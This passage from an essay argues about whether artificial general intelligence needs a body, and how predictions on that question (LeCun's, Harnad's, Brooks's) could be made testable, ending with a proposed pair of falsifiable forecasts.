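Tan and Jaiswal also move from what AGI needs to what would convince researchers that it had arrived. They argue that because no agreed test for AGI exists, recognizing it would require something like a consensus among leading researchers. In their account, superhuman performance at intellectual tasks and wide formal knowledge haven't convinced people, but good scores on written tests of common sense would convince some. They conclude that their long robot demonstration would be a "truer and more definitive reflection of AGI".

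The conclusion doesn't follow, because the evidence that a thing is present can differ from what the thing needs in order to exist. For example, a passport is evidence of Norwegian citizenship, but a Norwegian who loses her passport is still a citizen.

Tan and Jaiswal argue separately that AGI requires a body. They admit that systems without one have matched people at many intellectual abilities, and claim only that AGI as a whole can't emerge in such systems. But they don't list what the whole includes. They write that there has always seemed to be "something more" missing, and unless they name it, a critic can't produce a system that has it.

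### From what a system does to what it understands

Fellous and colleagues end their discussion of embodiment by distinguishing *simulated* from *actual* general intelligence. They suggest that language models may already be showing the simulated kind and that a body may be key to the actual kind. They don't explain how to tell the two apart. If a disembodied system did every intellectual job as well as people for ten years, a defender of the embodiment claim could still say that its intelligence was only simulated.

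In most intellectual work, simulating an ability seems to produce the same result as having it. A simulated chess player really does win the game, and if a system that only simulates mathematical ability writes a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, it has written a proof. A simulated fire, by contrast, doesn't burn down a house.

Researchers could make the distinction testable. Fellous and colleagues list features they consider crucial for intelligent embodied agents, including rapid adaptation, learning and memory. If "actual" intelligence meant that a system kept learning from its experience for years, researchers could check whether it did. But that would be a test for lasting memory, which a system might have without a body.

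LeCun sometimes makes a similar move. He told an audience in April that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That remark alone would allow him to dismiss any success that involves language. But he usually also names things that a smart machine ought to be able to do.

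Harnad gives the most carefully worked-out version in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a published conversation with two chatbots. He separates what a tool can do from what it understands, and calls language models "ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user". To understand words, he says, a system must be able to detect and interact with the things that at least some of them refer to. His criterion, T3, is that nobody can distinguish the system's performance from a person's, either in what it says or in what it does as a robot. The test is open-ended, unlike the ten-minute conversations of the Loebner Prize.

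Harnad is more specific than Fellous and colleagues, because a machine could pass or fail his test, T3. But T3 includes robotic ability, so a disembodied system fails automatically, however good its intellectual work is. Harnad also thinks understanding requires sentience, the capacity to feel, and says he can't explain how sentience arises.

Harnad may be right about this. Whether a system that proves theorems means anything by its symbols is a serious question, and philosophers can try to answer it without making a dated prediction. The answer could matter, for example, to someone deciding whether a machine can sincerely promise something.

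Harnad's thesis that a disembodied machine would lack understanding can't by itself support a forecast. People who forecast cognitive AGI want to know when a machine will be able to do the work of a lawyer or a chemist. As Chalmers's point about schminking implies, a machine that did the work without understanding it would still count. To argue that the lack of understanding will delay AGI, Harnad would need to add that it will cause some particular failure, such as bad experimental designs, and that more training of the same kind won't fix the failure. The thesis would then be empirical, and a disembodied system could refute it by designing good experiments.

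### A wall with no date

LeCun told an audience in January that scaling up or refining the current paradigm will not produce human-level intelligence (The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*). The next month he said the same of training only on text, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Either statement would be refuted if the method it rules out produced human-level intelligence. But neither statement indicates where or when progress will stop, so any new ability short of that level is compatible with both.

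The phrase "refining the current paradigm" is also vague. If a language model with a much better memory reached human level, LeCun could say that the memory was the change of paradigm he had called for. He might be right, but we couldn't tell unless he had said beforehand which changes count. His prediction about the object on the table could be tested because he gave a specific example, and it turned out to be wrong.

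On 4 July 2026, LeCun replied on X to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. LeCun (2026) objected that there are still no "level-5" self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere and in any conditions without human help. He added that no car can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager can, that no domestic robot can do what ten-year-olds do the first time they are asked, and that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. He concluded that "the G in AGI is nonsense."

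LeCun's examples have stayed largely the same, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* shows that he was already using the teenage driver and the ten-year-old in 2024, when the child's task was to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Only the driving time has changed, from 20 hours in that interview to 10 hours in January 2026 and "a few hours" in July. This is probably just loose talk, but a car that learned to drive in 15 hours would meet the 2024 standard and fail the later ones.

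Everything on LeCun's list is physical, so it concerns full-task AGI, and a disembodied system could match people at intellectual work without doing anything on the list. The ten-year-old would make a good standard with a little more detail. Someone could pick 50 household jobs, ask a robot to do each one once with no practice, and compare it with a group of children. The cat is harder to use, because LeCun doesn't say what a robot would have to do to be nearly as smart as one.

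His last sentence raises a different problem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and his co-authors call AGI a flawed concept because human intelligence isn't general either. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is extremely good at chess by human standards but not compared with computers (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*). If LeCun rejects the concept, he has no reason to say what AGI requires, and nobody should cite his posts as a prediction about it. His preferred phrase, "human-level intelligence", works better because a test can compare a machine with people whether or not human intelligence is general.

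### When changing a claim is honest

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The claim that "AGI will need the right kind of experience" rules out nothing, because whatever produced an AGI would count as the right kind of experience.

A person can honestly keep a theory after one bad result. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances, so when it fails, we can't tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions was wrong. A defender of the embodiment claim faced with an apparent disembodied AGI could reasonably ask whether the auditors had overlooked some robot data, or whether the test questions had leaked.

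Astronomers in the 1840s had this kind of choice. Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, and Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, called Vulcan, to explain it. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

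Both of Le Verrier's proposals were legitimate, although one was wrong, because he told other astronomers where to look. If he had explained the failed searches for Vulcan by saying it was invisible, that proposal would have become ad hoc.

Imre Lakatos used this to judge a whole series of changes. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain results that others have already found.

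By this standard, a defender can honestly respond to the mathematical results of 2026 by saying that a body matters only outside formal fields, if they also predict which experimental work disembodied systems will fail at. If the systems then succeed in biology and the defender exempts biology, and later chemistry, the programme is degenerating, even if each exemption looked reasonable at the time.

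### The same faults among opponents

People who think a body is unnecessary have even more need to be specific, because no number of failures can refute the claim that a disembodied AGI is possible. Someone can always say the system only needs more compute. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying he has heard for a quarter of a century that the problems will be solved next year "with a little bit more data".

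More data and computing power have solved many problems in that time, so the people Marcus has in mind weren't always wrong. But if someone promises that more of either will solve a problem and doesn't say how much more, no observation can refute the promise.

Opponents of the claim can also make their position true by definition. R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years. He described AGI as a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical tasks, so it implies that AGI won't need a robot to perform them, just as including robots, as Tan and Jaiswal do, implies that it will. Brockman's percentage is also hard to evaluate, because he didn't say what 50% would have looked like.

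Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, used a lower bar when he said that AGI had already arrived. He meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia, so he evidently didn't mean that AI could match people across all intellectual work.

Enthusiasts also stretch words. Brooks once tweeted that astronauts had reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the Apollo programme used Kalman filtering, a method for estimating a spacecraft's position from imperfect measurements, and argued that this was machine learning because it updates probabilities as data comes in. Brooks answered that people use "learning" to mean saving something that can be used on a similar problem later, which a Kalman filter doesn't do. Calling the filter machine learning is much like calling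 a network router embodied, because in both cases a word is defined so broadly that a favourite idea gets credit for a success it had little to do with.

### What loose wording is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a vague claim can protect a belief. Suppose someone gives the necessity claim a probability of 30%. In its precise version, the claim makes a certain result very unlikely, giving it a probability of 5%, compared with 50% if the claim is false. If the result occurs, their belief falls to

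(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04.

Now suppose they had worded the claim so loosely that the same result had a probability of 45% if it was true. Their belief falls only to

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28.

It would take about 22 independent results of this kind to damage the loose version as much as one damages the precise version.

The difference also affects forecasts. The person in the earlier examples expects AGI to take 20 years by the embodied route and five by the faster route, so their expected wait starts at 9.5 years. After the evidence, it falls to about 5.6 years with the precise version and 9.2 with the loose one. Someone who stated the precise version beforehand but defends the loose one afterwards therefore forecasts a wait more than three and a half years longer than they should, given the evidence.

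But a claim too vague to be easily refuted also gains little support from evidence in its favor. If the result had not occurred, belief in the precise version would have risen to 45%, but belief in the loose version only to 32%.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks offers the best model of how to risk being proved wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Each prediction is marked "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime". He also predicted that people would try to claim that things on the list had already happened.

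In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this. He didn't mark the prediction as wrong, because people can still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. He created a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened but companies haven't delivered what they promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he explains that he still wants to claim accuracy in such cases.

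A Hacker News thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, shows how hard this is to judge. A reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per reported disengagement in 2024. Another reader replied that a disengagement is a return to full manual control, not a request for remote advice. Bhelkey then agreed that a car needing advice every 10 to 20 minutes wouldn't qualify as self-driving. The two had been arguing about how often Waymo's cars need remote advice, a number Waymo doesn't publish. Brooks could have avoided much of the dispute by stating in 2018 how much remote help he would allow.

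Some evidence supports him. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and cars blocked the streets.

Brooks's prediction about home robots led to a similar argument. He had predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around nearly any American home, with its steps and clutter. When he reviewed the prediction, he excluded small four-legged robots as unsafe near children and unable to do anything useful. Bhelkey correctly objected that the original prediction mentioned neither safety nor usefulness, which makes excluding robots on those grounds look ad hoc. But another reader gave a better reason to exclude them. They scramble over clutter, and Brooks had asked for a robot that could find its way around it.

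Brooks has also changed a criterion in a way that made his own prediction easier to refute. He had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in the summer of 2026 he decided that services with remote help would count. He then marked the prediction as correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. His reasoning is plausible, but the grade is still partly a forecast because he gave it before the deadline.

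"No earlier than" predictions also have a weakness, because they turn out right even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he now thinks 2027 was probably wildly optimistic. He expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" for the same reason. Giving both an earliest and a latest date, as he did for some predictions, tests a forecaster's expectations much better.

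His newer predictions are harder to grade. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* he says the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has since added that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. A timed set of tasks like Holson's would make this prediction testable.

Since Brooks grades his own predictions, readers also depend on his records. His 2018 post gives 2022 as the earliest year for a more limited taxi service with fixed stops, but his later tables give 2021, although he says he hasn't altered the predictions. The error doesn't affect the grade, but it is a good reason for someone else to keep the official copy. One reader in the Hacker News thread preferred prediction markets because forecasters there don't grade themselves.

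### One statement for each side

A testable version of the claim must specify the system, its training data, the task, the threshold for success, the date and the judge. It should also predict something that would be surprising if the claim were false. "No disembodied AGI by 2030" would give the claim little support if it came true, because many people who reject the claim make the same prediction.

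A defender could instead predict that controlling a body improves thinking. The first statement below tests this with the passenger comparison described earlier. The second is for someone who thinks text, images and digital interaction can be enough for AGI. The numbers are only suggestions.

| | Statement for a defender | Statement for an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Models of four sizes that control a simulated body, each paired with a passenger of the same design | One disembodied model with software tools, unchanged between tasks |
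| **Training data** | The same text for both, plus the same simulated experience, live for one and recorded for the other | Text, images, video and software; auditors confirm that there are no robot data and no simulated bodies |
| **Task** | 1,000 problems with no physical content, written after training ends | 200 two-week projects from 20 intellectual occupations, including laboratory planning and structural engineering |
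| **Threshold** | At the largest size, the controllers make at least 20% fewer errors than the passengers, and their lead is bigger than at the smallest size | In at least 18 occupations, experts who don't know who did the work rate the model's work at least as good as an experienced professional's in half the projects |
| **Date** | Results by 31 December 2029 | Passed by 31 December 2030 |
| **Judge** | A university group that neither side funds, named before training starts | Nine people: three chosen by each side, and three chosen by those six |

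Before the work begins, both sides should write down how probable they think each outcome is and agree on what happens if nobody funds the simulator experiment. The fairest rule is probably to cancel the prediction and give neither side credit.

If the controllers show no lead, a defender could still believe that AGI requires a body, but would have to give up the idea that acting in a simulated world makes a model better at thinking in general. If no model passes the other test by the end of 2030, disembodied AGI may still be possible, but the opponent's forecast was wrong. The opponent should then choose a later date and also become less confident in the approach.

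Some defenders of the claim will say that a simulated body was never good enough. They should say so before the experiment starts and propose a version with real robots that they would accept.
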